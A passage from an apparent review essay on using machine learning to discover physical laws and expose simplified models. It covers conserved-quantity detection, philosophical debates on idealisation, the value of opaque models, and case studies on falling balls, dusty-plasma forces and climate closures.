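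The oscillator's points spread along the circle but hardly at all across it. Liu and Tegmark count one conserved quantity for each direction that has less than a tenth of the spread it would have if the total were divided equally among all directions.

The program found the right number of conserved quantities for all five simulated systems in Liu and Tegmark's test. For example, a planet moving in a plane has four numbers for its position and velocity, and its closed orbit is a one-dimensional curve, which leaves three conserved quantities: the energy, the angular momentum and the direction of the ellipse's long axis. The formula-search program AI Feynman then found formulas for 10 of the 13 conserved quantities in the five systems. Any function of a conserved quantity, such as the square of the energy, is also conserved, so Liu and Tegmark set a convention for the search by requiring the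 formula to equal 1 on one path and 2 on another.

Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022), in *AI Poincaré 2.0*, found formulas for 16 of 20 quantities, but their program started from the equations of motion instead of recordings. If the law is d**x**/dt = **f**(**x**), a quantity H stays constant exactly when

∇H · **f** = 0

The program trains several networks to satisfy this condition, with a penalty that pushes them towards different quantities. Separately, it tests formulas from shortest to longest. Like a physicist deriving a conservation law, it starts from a known law of motion, so its results add no evidence from observation.

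In *Automated Discovery of Conservation Laws via Hybrid Neural ODE-Transformers*, Doshi (2025) works from noisy recordings. One network learns the motion, a second proposes formulas for conserved quantities, and a numerical check tests them. *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (2024) also begins by learning the motion, but with a Hamiltonian network. That network imposes the first conserved quantity, so the method discovers only the later ones.

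### Constants that are not laws

A short piece of any path is a curve, which has one dimension, so any system recorded only briefly would appear to have N − 1 conserved quantities. Liu and Tegmark's method therefore assumes that the recording is long enough for the path to fill the whole surface it can reach.

The problem is more general than one method. Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, start from a theorem about any system whose state consists of d numbers. Near every state in which the system is not at rest, d − 1 independent quantities stay constant, even if the system is chaotic or has friction. Take a point that spirals into a centre, so that its distance r shrinks as e^(−γt) while its angle θ increases steadily with time. The quantity

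θ + (ln r)/γ

stays constant, because it is just the angle at which the point started. But it has no value at the centre, and near the centre it changes without limit. A program that sampled only a small patch of the spiral could report it as a law.

Adriazola and colleagues deal with this by counting the independent constants in a small region, then repeating the search in larger regions and tracking how the number falls. A quantity that stays constant over a large region is a better candidate for a law. Their program needs the system's rates of change at states throughout each region, so a few recordings from one part of it would not be enough.

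A special path can also give a misleading count. A double pendulum released with both arms at about 65 degrees repeats its motion exactly, and AI Poincaré then counts three conserved quantities. Energy is conserved in general, but the other two quantities are constant only on that path.

A quantity may also be conserved only approximately. Liu and Tegmark simulated a planet under a force that weakens as 1/r^(2+ε), where ε is small. The long axis of the orbit turns by roughly ε per revolution, so its direction stops looking constant after about 1/ε revolutions. If ε were 0.001, a recording of a hundred revolutions would still show three conserved quantities. An error in the exponent that would make Gauss's law false could therefore pass unnoticed here too. A long enough recording would reveal the error, and the time at which the number of conserved quantities dropped would indicate its size.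 Weak friction has a similar effect. In a test by Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark with a friction of 0.01, a network found the energy and scored it as almost perfectly constant.

Noise has the opposite effect and hides real conserved quantities. It scatters the points off the surface, so at distances smaller than the noise they seem to fill every dimension. The surface's curvature has the same effect at large distances, so the method works only at distances in between. In a simulation of three bodies under gravity, even the four simplest conserved quantities were easy to recover only when the noise was below about 0.01 in the simulation's units.

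A network trained to find a constant quantity may not find the energy. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output a number that changes little along each recording but differs between recordings. The R² between this number and the energy was 0.71 for projectiles and below 0.001 for pendulums and springs. Adding a weak hint from the true energy at the start of each recording raised it to at least 0.996. The network likely failed without the hint because the loss compared states only 0.005 seconds apart, and any smooth quantity, including the pendulum's angle, is nearly constant over such a short time.

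In *From Data to Laws*, Ray (2026) designed a program to avoid false laws. It trains ten networks from different starting points, keeps the one with the most constant output, and searches for a formula. It then rejects any formula that varies too much along a path or too little between paths. In simulations, the program found a law for all four systems that Ray classes as having one and none for the other five, and it tolerated moderate noise. But Ray chose the search method to suit each system, for example by supplying logarithms for a predator–prey model whose conserved quantity contains them. The systems classed as having no law include a double pendulum, which conserves energy unless friction or an outside force acts on it.

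### Energy inside a world model

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) searched for a conserved quantity inside a network that nobody had designed to have one. The network was DreamerV3, a world model that can predict further video frames from its internal state. Bao trained three copies on 204 short videos of a simulated frictionless pendulum, without giving them angles, velocities or energies.

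Bao then summarised each internal state in 12 numbers and considered every polynomial in them up to the fourth degree, which has 1,819 terms. The search looked for the polynomial with the smallest ratio

(variance along each video) / (variance over all videos)

and used the network's own predicted steps to choose among the best candidates. In all three copies, the result had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's true energy.

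This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same search in six untrained networks gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91. For a frictionless pendulum, energy is essentially the only quantity that is constant along a path and differs between paths. Any internal state that retains the angle and velocity will therefore contain the energy in some form. Training mainly made the result consistent across copies of the network.

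Networks trained on a damped pendulum provide a better control. Every damped path ends at the same point of rest, so a continuous quantity that stayed constant along every path would have to have the same value everywhere. The search found nothing comparable in these networks, and its best candidates had correlations with energy below 0.1.

When the networks trained on frictionless pendulums predicted 50 frames without seeing new ones, the energy-like quantity drifted. At every step, Bao adjusted the internal state to bring the quantity part of the way back to its starting value, which cut the error in the predicted frames by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 per cent in the three copies. The same correction with random polynomials typically raised the error by 54 per cent. But in one copy, 3 of the 20 random polynomials did better than the energy-like quantity, and the best cut the error by 21.9 per cent.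 Bao has no explanation for this. The small but consistent gains suggest that the drift contributes to the errors, though the evidence comes from a single simple system.

Bukowski and colleagues found a similar drift in a network that generates motion step by step, even though they encouraged it to keep energy constant. In the generated motion, a pendulum's energy varied by about 0.2 per cent of the range of energies in the data, over recordings of one second. They emphasise that this was 36,000 times the variation in the true motion, but the true motion was a simulation in which energy varied only through tiny numerical errors.

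### Letting the data decide about friction

A design can also leave the question of conservation open. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026), the networks have, apart from any outside driving force, the form

d**z**/dt = L∇E − σ**z**_f

where **z** is the state, E is a learned energy, and **z**_f is the part of the state on which friction can act. The researchers supply the matrix L, which plays the role of Hamilton's equations. The friction rate σ is the square of a learned number, so it can be zero but never negative.

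In one test, charged particles on a ring exchanged energy with an electromagnetic field. Wang and colleagues trained a single network on recordings labelled as with or without friction, but did not give it the friction rate, σ. It learned σ = 0.481 where the true rate was 0.5, and σ = 0.000012 where there was no friction. For a fluid, the learned rates were 0.500 and 0.00014. When the researchers allowed σ to be negative, three of five networks learned a slightly negative rate for the frictionless case, which creates energy from nothing. The network therefore learned from the data that energy stays constant without friction, but the researchers had imposed the sign of σ.

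These networks, with about 9,000 parameters, also remained stable in all five runs for 50,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the training recordings, whereas ordinary networks of the same size failed in all five. Stability required two further assumptions. The learned energy had to keep rising as states became more extreme, and the field's force on the particles had to come from the same energy as the particles' effect on the field. When a network learned these two effects separately, only one run in five stayed stable.

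In all ten runs, the structured networks could also predict what would happen if the particles' charge changed sign, because the researchers had specified how charge enters the equations. Ordinary networks managed this in only two of ten runs, and even those with up to 100 million parameters did not do it reliably. But the structured networks also failed where the researchers had not specified how a quantity enters the equations. Changing the exponent in the fluid's pressure law raised their error about a billionfold, while a version with the correct dependence built in handled the change. Wang and colleagues state that their work is not unsupervised law discovery.

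## Why physicists simplify, and what an opaque model is worth

A pendulum's energy stays exactly constant only without friction, and every real pendulum has some. Physicists know this but still teach the frictionless pendulum. Using machine-learned laws to expose the harm that simplifications do requires knowing why people simplify and when it misleads them. A trained network may leave out less than a textbook formula does, but nobody can read the rule it has learned.

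### Reasons for leaving things out

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealisations by why scientists make them. In Galilean idealisation, a term from the philosopher Ernan McMullin, a physicist distorts a system to make the calculation manageable and means to remove the distortion later, for instance by treating the Sun as fixed before allowing it to move. Minimalist idealisation isolates the cause that matters. A physicist explaining why orbits are ellipses needs only the Sun's inverse-square pull and has no plan to add Jupiter's later. In the third kind, scientists keep several models of the same thing that contradict one another, because no single model serves every purpose. A ship designer treats water as a continuous fluid, while a chemist studying how salt spreads treats it as a collection of molecules.

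According to seminar notes by Bakshi, McMullin also distinguished between simplifying the description of a system (construct idealisation) and simplifying the system itself (causal idealisation). Galileo simplified the system itself when he rolled polished balls down smooth slopes to reduce friction. A learner that receives only data from such experiments will reproduce the simplification, even though nobody has written it into an equation.

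A simplification is safest when someone has worked out where it fails. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation puts both effects back:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

where a measures the attraction and b the room that the molecules take up. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use this example to explain how a less simplified model can justify a simpler one. As a and b shrink to zero, the van der Waals equation turns into the ideal gas law, and at realistic values it gives the size of the error. For one mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin, the ideal law's pressure is 0.06 per cent too high in a 25-litre container and about 4 per cent too high in a quarter-litre one. The van der Waals equation is an idealisation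 too, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but it is good enough to show where the simpler law breaks down.

McMullin thought this supported realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true of the world. If a model's predictions keep improving as physicists put back what it left out, the model probably had the rest about right. Newton's account of the planets fits this pattern well. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which the electron orbits the nucleus, also improved this way. Bohr had ignored relativity, and when Arnold Sommerfeld put it back, the model predicted the fine splitting of lines in hydrogen's spectrum. Yet quantum mechanics, which replaced the model, has no definite orbits. Steady improvement is therefore evidence for a model's central picture, but not proof of it.

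### Whether fundamental laws are true

Nancy Cartwright drew a more radical conclusion in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, a chapter of her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*. As physicists usually state it, the law of gravitation gives the force between any two bodies. If the bodies are also charged, the actual force combines gravity with the electric force, so the law gives the wrong answer. In a hydrogen atom, the electric attraction between the electron and the proton is about 2 × 10³⁹ times the gravitational one. Coulomb's law fails for the same reason, since it leaves out gravity.

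An easy fix is to restrict each law to bodies on which no other force acts. Cartwright accepts that the restricted law may be true, but it does not apply to most real situations, where the unrestricted law is false.

Realists reply that the law of gravitation was never about the total force. It gives gravity's contribution, and a separate rule, the addition of forces, gives the total. Cartwright objects that adding forces is something physicists do in calculations, and that only the total force is real. The behaviour of charged bodies gives some reason to side with the realists. Suppose that every body in a set of recordings has the same ratio s of charge to mass. With k = 1/(4πε₀), the attraction between two of them is

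F = (G − ks²) m₁m₂ / r²

A learner would find one inverse-square law, with a constant smaller than G, and could not separate the two forces. If the charges vary independently of the masses, it could split the force into one part that depends only on the masses and another that depends only on the charges. The first part has the same G whatever the charges are. That would be a strange coincidence if gravity's contribution were only a step in a calculation.

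Earman, Roberts and Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, also deny that every physical law carries a hidden "other things being equal". Carl Hoefer defends universal laws more broadly, arguing that the recent history of physics provides strong and varied evidence for them. Cartwright maintains her position in *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine. She grants that a magnet can lift a pin but denies that such cases show the laws of magnetism apply everywhere.

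Her argument is a warning for machine learning even if the realists are right. A learner trained where several causes always act together can predict well under those conditions without separating the causes, but its rule will then fail when one of them changes.

### When a simplification becomes a bias

A simplification becomes a bias when it causes a systematic error, one in the same direction whenever the circumstances are the same, and people have stopped checking for it. Being false does not by itself make a simplification harmful.

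The simplified pendulum, with θ in place of sin θ, has the period T₀ = 2π√(L/g) at every release angle, where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The true period is longer, so the simplified pendulum gradually runs ahead:

| Release angle | True period exceeds T₀ by | Swings until the prediction is half a swing ahead, without friction |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.05% | about 1,050 |
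| 20° | 0.8% | 65 |
| 60° | 7.3% | 7 |
| 90° | 18% | 3 |

Galileo wrote in 1638 that a pendulum released at 80 degrees would stay in time with one released at 5 degrees for hundreds of swings. The wide swing takes about 14 per cent longer. Galileo believed the period was constant, so for him the assumption was a bias. A student who uses the constant-period formula today also has the full equation, whose first correction, θ₀²/16, gives the approximate size of the error, where θ₀ is the release angle in radians.

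Luo and Chua point out that whether an error is small enough depends on the purpose, but this does not make it a matter of taste. At 5 degrees, the error does not matter to a child on a swing, but a pendulum clock regulated at 5 degrees gains about 15 seconds a day if its swing shrinks to 4 degrees.

A black-box network trained only on swings under 5 degrees would probably learn the constant period too, even though no human had simplified anything. For a pendulum one metre long, the period at 5 degrees exceeds T₀ by about a millisecond, while a camera that takes 100 frames per second leaves ten milliseconds between frames. Short recordings would therefore not show that the period depends on the angle. If the network applied the same rule at 60 degrees, it would be wrong by 7 per cent, and its users would have no fuller equation from which to predict the error.

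The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that scientists in general make little effort to remove idealisations or control their influence. Luo and Chua respond that this is true only if checking an idealised model means comparing it with a complete description of the world, which nobody has. Physicists can instead compare it with a less simplified model, a different kind of model, or measurements.

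The first solutions of Einstein's equations for black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced the singularities, but the equations were too hard to solve without it. In 1965 Roger Penrose avoided solving them by studying which paths light and matter can take. He proved that singularities form under much more general conditions, without assuming symmetry. This showed that the singularities in Einstein's theory were not just a product of the simplification, though a better theory might still have none.

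### Simplicity as a virtue and as a bias

A formula with few adjustable numbers has little freedom to fit noise, and it can stay accurate surprisingly far outside the range of the data. Suppose better timing of the narrow swings had revealed the first correction to the pendulum's equation, which replaces θ with θ − θ³/6. At 60 degrees, the corrected equation gives a period 7.7 per cent longer than T₀, close to the true 7.3 per cent, although none of the data came from swings wider than 5 degrees.

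Errors in a simple model are also easier to trace. If a pendulum clock starts to gain 15 seconds a day, its owner can go through the possible causes. A steel rod shortens as it cools, but the clock gains only about half a second a day for each degree Celsius of cooling. The room would have to be nearly 30 degrees colder to explain the error, so a smaller swing is a more likely cause. The parameters of a large network do not correspond to separate causes in this way.

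Udrescu and Tegmark argue in *Symbolic Pregression* (2021) that simple models tend to predict more accurately than black boxes over long periods, and that this is why spacecraft navigation relies on Newton's law of gravitation instead of a network that approximates it. A compact theory can also predict kinds of things that nobody has observed. Makke and Chawla cite the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted in 1964 and experimenters detected in 2012. Machine learning helped pick out its signal, but only as a tool for data analysis.

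One explanation for why short formulas work is sparsity, meaning that few of the possible influences actually exist. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, regards sparsity as the principle that connects physics with machine learning. Thirty tiny magnets that can each point up or down have 2³⁰ possible arrangements, or about a billion, and a rule that gave each arrangement its own energy would need that many numbers. If each magnet has an energy of its own and otherwise affects the others only in pairs, 466 numbers are enough. If the magnets form a row and the only energy comes from identical interactions between neighbours, one number is enough.

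An unfamiliar system may not be so sparse. Most conceivable rules have no short description. If we write rules as strings of zeros and ones of a fixed length, there are too few shorter strings to describe them all, so fewer than one rule in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Nature's rules are not a random sample of the conceivable ones, but physicists also select the problems they study. They have had their greatest successes with systems that have short laws, such as planets and hydrogen atoms, and this may make nature look simpler than it is. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, accept that some domains may have no general law and suggest that learners look there for reusable mechanisms, such as a biochemical pathway.

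A preference for simplicity can remove the effect under study. Udrescu and Tegmark's program takes simulated videos of a moving rocket, some of them warped as if by a lens, and searches for coordinates in which the motion is simple. It recovered the right form of the law for five kinds of motion, including fall under gravity. Their measure of simplicity can include a penalty on acceleration, but they turned it off for four of the five kinds, including gravity. If the penalty were on and every recording showed a ball dropped from rest, a program could avoid the penalty by using the square root of the distance fallen as its coordinate. This coordinate grows steadily with time, so the acceleration would be zero and gravity would seem to vanish.

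### Models that nobody can read

Astronomers used Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles to predict planetary positions for more than a thousand years. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, predictions barely improved when Newton's theory replaced it, and the real gain was a single law covering orbits, falling apples and tides. That comparison leaves out Kepler, whose ellipses had already reduced the errors for Mars from several degrees to a fraction of a degree. Still, accuracy and unification are different gains, and an opaque network offers at most accuracy.

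Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity. One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a board represent two groups of people. A coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model shows that mild preferences could cause segregation. Finding out whether they do so in real cities requires evidence about real people, which researchers gathered only years later. Knowing how a computer runs the model, or where each coin goes, would not help answer that question.

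She then compares networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so they can learn from the patterns the network finds. Another network received photographs of two people, one gay and one straight, and had to classify which was which. With five photographs of each person, it was right for 91 per cent of pairs of men and 83 per cent of pairs of women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating-site pictures. Sullivan concludes that the network provides no understanding of what causes sexual orientation, because evidence linking facial appearance to those causes is missing.

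The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but it cannot show that opacity is harmless, because opacity was the same in every case. Schelling's rule also fits into one sentence, whereas nobody can state the function that a trained network computes. And researchers have to learn something about the network itself to find out whether it relies on grooming or face shape.

Experiments on physical systems give each side some support. Liu and colleagues had to examine the internal activity of their orbit networks to find out which ones calculated forces. But Hakim and Masanam did not need to read any of Pangu-Weather's parameters to show that it responds to several disturbances much as air does. Such tests can reduce link uncertainty while the model remains opaque, but only for the disturbances that someone thinks of trying. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning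 Models* (2022), Sullivan herself accepts that scientists need more transparency when a mistake would have worse consequences.

Posner and colleagues hold that explanation requires a mechanism that people can reuse in other situations. They use a standard example from philosophy, in which we know the Sun's angle and can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations are equally accurate, but the height explains the shadow, not the other way around. A network trained only to predict one from the other could succeed without learning this difference. Posner and colleagues add that studying a network's internals shows how the network works, which may differ from how the world works.

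Philosophers call a model phenomenological if it describes a regularity without deriving it from a mechanism. Kepler's ellipses described the planets' orbits without explaining them, and they were certainly physics. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes that machine-learning models belong in this class. If so, an accurate black box can count as physics, just as Kepler's rules did, although his rules were short enough for Newton to derive them from a deeper theory.

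Even so, a black box could help expose a simplification. Suppose physicists knew only the constant-period rule, trained a network on pendulum swings of every width, and used it to predict the period at many angles. An accurate network would predict a period 0.8 per cent longer than the rule gives at 20 degrees and 3.1 per cent longer at 40 degrees, about four times the excess for twice the angle. The physicists could infer that the rule was wrong and that its error grows roughly as the square of the angle. They would still have to confirm the pattern on real pendulums and work out its cause.

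Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen physicist who studies AI as a tool for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He considers this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns*, 2026). He thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

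Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried to teach people concepts a network has learned. Chess grandmasters studied positions that illustrated ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. They became better at solving puzzles based on these ideas, and their comments suggested that they had partly understood them. But chess has fixed rules and an exact state, so concepts from a physics network might be harder to teach.

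An opaque system can also produce physics that people can read. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected solved but unpublished problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60 per cent in preliminary results presented in September, and that GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90 per cent of the full set. Physicists can check a written derivation line by line without knowing how the model found it, but they can't do this with a network that outputs only predictions.

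## Cases in which data corrected a simplified model

A network trained on wide pendulum swings could in principle reveal that the constant-period rule is wrong. In real experiments, physicists have to start from a residual, the gap between a simplified law's prediction and a measurement. The gap may come partly from the simplification and partly from faulty measurements or an effect nobody has considered. Researchers have used learning programs to study such gaps for falling balls, charged dust, ocean currents, clouds and solid materials. The dust experiment is the best evidence so far that a program can help expose a mistaken assumption, although nobody yet knows what should replace that assumption.

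### Ten balls dropped from a bridge

Without air, every ball dropped near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. De Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of Physics From Data*, tested whether a program could discover this from ordinary recordings of balls dropped from a bridge in Vancouver, about 35 metres above the landing site. They dropped each ball twice and filmed it with a hand-held iPad at 15 frames per second. The ten balls with usable recordings included a golf ball, two basketballs and four whiffle balls, which are light plastic balls with holes.

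The balls landed at different times, though all within a second of one another. Denser balls tended to land sooner, which seems to support Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. But the basketballs landed about as soon as the densest balls. The usual formula for air resistance helps to explain both facts. It gives the force on a ball as

F = ½ρv²AC

where ρ is the density of air, v the ball's speed, A the area of its cross-section, and C a drag coefficient that depends on its surface and on how the air flows around it. Dividing by the ball's mass gives the rate at which the air slows it:

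¾ C (ρ/ρ_b) v²/D

where ρ_b is the ball's density and D its diameter. A basketball has only a fourteenth of a golf ball's density, but its diameter is more than five times as large. Its size and speed also put it in a range where C is low.

The researchers used SINDy, the method that selects terms from a list, with ten candidates: the powers and products of height x and velocity v up to the third degree. When they fitted each ball separately, most of the equations included a term for height, which has no physical basis here, and two had no air resistance at all. They then required all the balls to have the same terms, though with different coefficients, and dropped any term whose coefficient averaged less than 0.15 in size across the ten balls. Only a constant and a term in v remained:

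| Ball | Acceleration, first drop | Acceleration, second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | −9.34 + 0.05v | −9.44 − 0.03v |
| Baseball | −8.51 + 0.14v | −7.56 + 0.14v |
| Blue basketball | −6.71 + 0.15v | −7.50 + 0.07v |
| Whiffle ball 1 | −8.24 − 0.34v | −9.44 − 0.43v |
| Whiffle ball 2 | −9.81 − 0.56v | −9.79 − 0.48v |

The velocity v is negative during a fall, so a minus sign before the second term means that the air slows the ball, while a plus sign means that the air speeds it up, which still air cannot do. The constants should all be −9.8, but they differ between balls, and taken at face value they would mean that gravitational acceleration differs from ball to ball.

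The two whiffle balls in the table are identical, yet in the first drop their constants differ by 1.57. At 7 metres per second both equations give an acceleration of about 5.9 downwards, because weaker drag in one equation offsets its weaker gravity. Averaging over more balls would not have solved the problem, because the errors mostly go in the same direction. The constants from all twenty drops average −8.5, and only one exceeds 9.8 in size.

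### Separating gravity from air

A discrepancy model is a separate term, fitted to data, for the gap between a simplified law and measurements. For the falling balls it would be the d in

acceleration = −9.8 + d

where the first part is the same for every ball and d depends on the ball and its speed. Physicists can then check whether d behaves as air resistance should. It must be zero for a ball at rest and must always oppose the motion. For whiffle ball 2, the first drop gives d = −0.01 − 0.56v, which passes both tests. For the blue basketball it gives d = 3.09 + 0.15v. Air would then push a motionless ball upwards with almost a third of the strength of gravity, and push it downwards once it fell faster than about 21 metres per second. This residual can't be air resistance alone.

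If nobody knew the value 9.8, one ball would not be enough to separate gravity from drag, because any constant could move from one to the other. Two balls can be enough. Suppose that they have the same size and surface, but one has twice the mass, and that at the same speed the lighter ball accelerates at 5.8 and the heavier one at 7.8. The air pushes equally hard on both, so it slows the heavier ball half as much. The difference of 2.0 is therefore half of the amount by which drag reduces the lighter ball's acceleration. The full reduction is 4.0, and adding it to 5.8 gives 9.8 for gravity. This calculation depends on assuming that gravity accelerates both balls equally and that the force of drag does not depend on mass.

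De Silva and colleagues made a weaker assumption, that all the balls obey equations with the same terms. An early version of their paper, *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019), claimed that this assumption was enough to identify "a viable discrepancy model". The published version reports instead that discrepancies persist.

In simulations with drag proportional to v, the shared-terms method found the right terms even when the heights had errors of half a metre. It failed when the researchers added a small term in v², even without noise, because the coefficient of about 0.1 fell below the method's threshold for keeping a term. The threshold applies to the size of the coefficient, which changes with the units, and a term with a small coefficient can still strongly affect the motion. For example, a drag of 0.1v² would balance gravity at about 10 metres per second. Lowering the threshold let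 in false terms. With a more realistic drag force, the method never found a v² term, however many measurements it received.

Linear drag was still useful for prediction. The researchers fitted each model to one drop and used it to predict the ball's height 2.8 seconds into the other drop. Adding a term in v to the constant-acceleration model clearly reduced the errors, but also adding a v² term made little difference. More complicated equations did slightly worse, and when the researchers extended the forecast to 15 seconds, the golf ball's predicted speed grew without limit.

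De Silva and colleagues conclude that Galileo's idea of constant acceleration required an intuitive leap that cannot be reproduced by regression on such data. That may be too strong for programs in general, since Wu and Tegmark's agent replaced 1.99999999 with 2 by itself. But a preference for round numbers would not turn −6.71 into −9.8. Galileo reduced the effect of air by using ramps, but he first had to suspect that air was a problem.

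### Forces between charged dust particles

Dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. Physicists have approximate formulas for the forces between the particles but no exact law. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues trained neural networks to find these forces from laboratory recordings, not from data generated by a known law or a simulation.

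The experiment used particles about a hundredth of a millimetre wide in argon at very low pressure, above a metal plate that turned the gas into plasma. Each particle picked up a negative charge of roughly 10,000 electrons, and the electric field near the plate held it up against gravity. A laser and a high-speed camera recorded the particles' positions in three dimensions 200 times a second.

The particles mostly repel one another, but positive ions stream down past them at more than 2 kilometres per second and gather below each one. A lower particle is attracted to the cloud of ions under a higher one, while the higher particle is less affected by the cloud under the lower one. The two particles therefore need not exert equal forces on each other. This doesn't violate Newton's third law, because the ions carry the remaining momentum.

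The researchers wrote the horizontal acceleration of particle i as

**a**ᵢ = Σⱼ **f**ᵢⱼ + **f**ᵢ(environment) − γᵢ**v**ᵢ

and trained three small networks together, one for each term:

- The first calculates the force per unit mass from another particle, using the horizontal distance between the two, their heights and a number that stands for each particle's size.
- The second calculates the force from the surroundings, using the particle's own position and size number.
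- The third calculates γᵢ, which measures the drag of the gas.

Each particle's average height served as the measure of its size, since heavier particles float lower. The networks take different inputs, which separates the force terms. For example, a force that changes when a neighbour moves has to come from the first network.

The design therefore imposed Newton's second law, forces that add up pair by pair, horizontal forces along the line between two particles, drag proportional to velocity, and interactions that are the same everywhere in the horizontal plane. It left open how the force depends on distance and height, whether the two forces within a pair are equal, and how they depend on particle size. Lemos and colleagues had to impose Newton's third law to find the planets' masses, but here that assumption would have hidden the effect of the ions.

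The networks accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in acceleration on parts of the recordings kept out of training. An R² of 0.99 still corresponds to a typical error of about 10 per cent, because the error is the square root of the unexplained share.

### Two assumptions about dust that failed

To interpret the learned forces, Yu and colleagues compared particles at the same height, where the forces within a pair should be equal. They fitted the standard formula for two charges in a plasma,

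F = (q₁q₂ / 4πε₀) × (1/r² + 1/(λr)) × e^(−r/λ)

in which the plasma weakens the repulsion beyond a distance λ, the screening length. The formula has the same mathematical form as the force between charges if photons had mass, although the cause is different.

The fitted values of the screening length λ differed by almost a factor of three and were larger for larger particles. λ is usually assumed to depend only on the plasma, which would give every pair of particles in the same place the same value. Yu and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from the ion clouds, which the formula leaves out. An earlier experiment had also found that λ grows with particle size, so this result confirms that a single screening length is a simplification and shows much more clearly that it fails.

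The second assumption concerns charge. In the simplest theory, a particle collects charge until it reaches a voltage V set by the plasma, so a sphere of diameter d has

q = 2πε₀dV

Mass m is proportional to d³, so a charge proportional to d is also proportional to m^(1/3). This relation comes from a model that assumes all particles at the same height have the same voltage and collisions between ions and gas atoms do not matter. Across five experiments, the measured exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure. If one particle has 2.6 times the mass of another, an exponent of 1/3 makes its charge 1.4 times as large, while an exponent of 0.80 makes it 2.1 times as large.

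The researchers checked this result by estimating each particle's mass twice, once from the forces between particles and once from the drag, and the two estimates agreed. This agreement is stronger evidence for the relative masses than for the absolute ones. Dividing every mass by four and every charge by two leaves the fitted forces unchanged, so the researchers had to set the average mass to the manufacturer's figure of 1.65 billionths of a gram. This choice does not affect the exponent, which stays the same when all the masses are multiplied by the same number.

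The second check was a simulation of 15 particles in which the standard assumptions were true. The method recovered an exponent of 0.31, close to the correct 1/3. It underestimated the screening length λ, giving values between 0.48 and 0.52 millimetres instead of 0.80, but did not produce a large false dependence on size. Its estimates of charge were typically 5 to 10 per cent too low, an error far too small to explain an exponent of 0.80.

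Nobody has explained the result. The exponent rises with pressure, so collisions with gas atoms are an obvious possible cause, but according to existing theory they should reduce the charge of larger particles and push the exponent below 1/3. Earlier experiments could easily have missed the effect. Heavier particles settle lower, where the plasma is different, so comparing particles at rest confounds size with height. The networks could separate the two because the particles moved up and down enough to pass through the same heights.

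Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) describes the work as a rare use of AI to find new physical laws. "Law" overstates the result, since there is no formula yet for how the exponent depends on pressure. But the experiment did show that a widely used relation fails in real data, and it measured the size of the error and its direction, which was unexpected. Justin Burton, one of the physicists, told eScienceCommons' *AI reveals new physics in dusty plasma* (2025) that the method "is not a black box". The individual networks are as hard to interpret as any others, but physicists can interpret the results because each network represents one known kind of force, and because they compared the learned forces with a textbook formula.

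### What a climate model's grid leaves out

Climate models use well-established equations for moving air and water, but they divide the world into cells that are often larger than an ocean eddy or a single cloud. The simplification is in how they treat motion inside a cell. Suppose the speed of a current rises steadily from 1 on one side of a cell to 3 on the other. The momentum it carries depends on the square of the speed, which averages 4.33 over the cell. The model stores only the average speed, 2, whose square is 4. The missing 0.33 is one-twelfth of the square of the difference in speed across the cell, so a model could estimate it from the speeds in neighbouring cells. Real eddies are less regular, and modellers need a closure, a formula that estimates the effect of the missing motion.

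Physicists have usually built closures by hand. According to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, they often choose a form based on a physical argument and assume that it holds at all scales and in all conditions. In 2020, Zanna and Bolton searched for the form in simulation data instead. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes how they averaged a detailed ocean simulation to imitate a coarse grid and calculated what the averaging had removed. They then used sparse regression to select the terms that best reproduced the missing part from the coarse velocities, temperatures and their changes across space.

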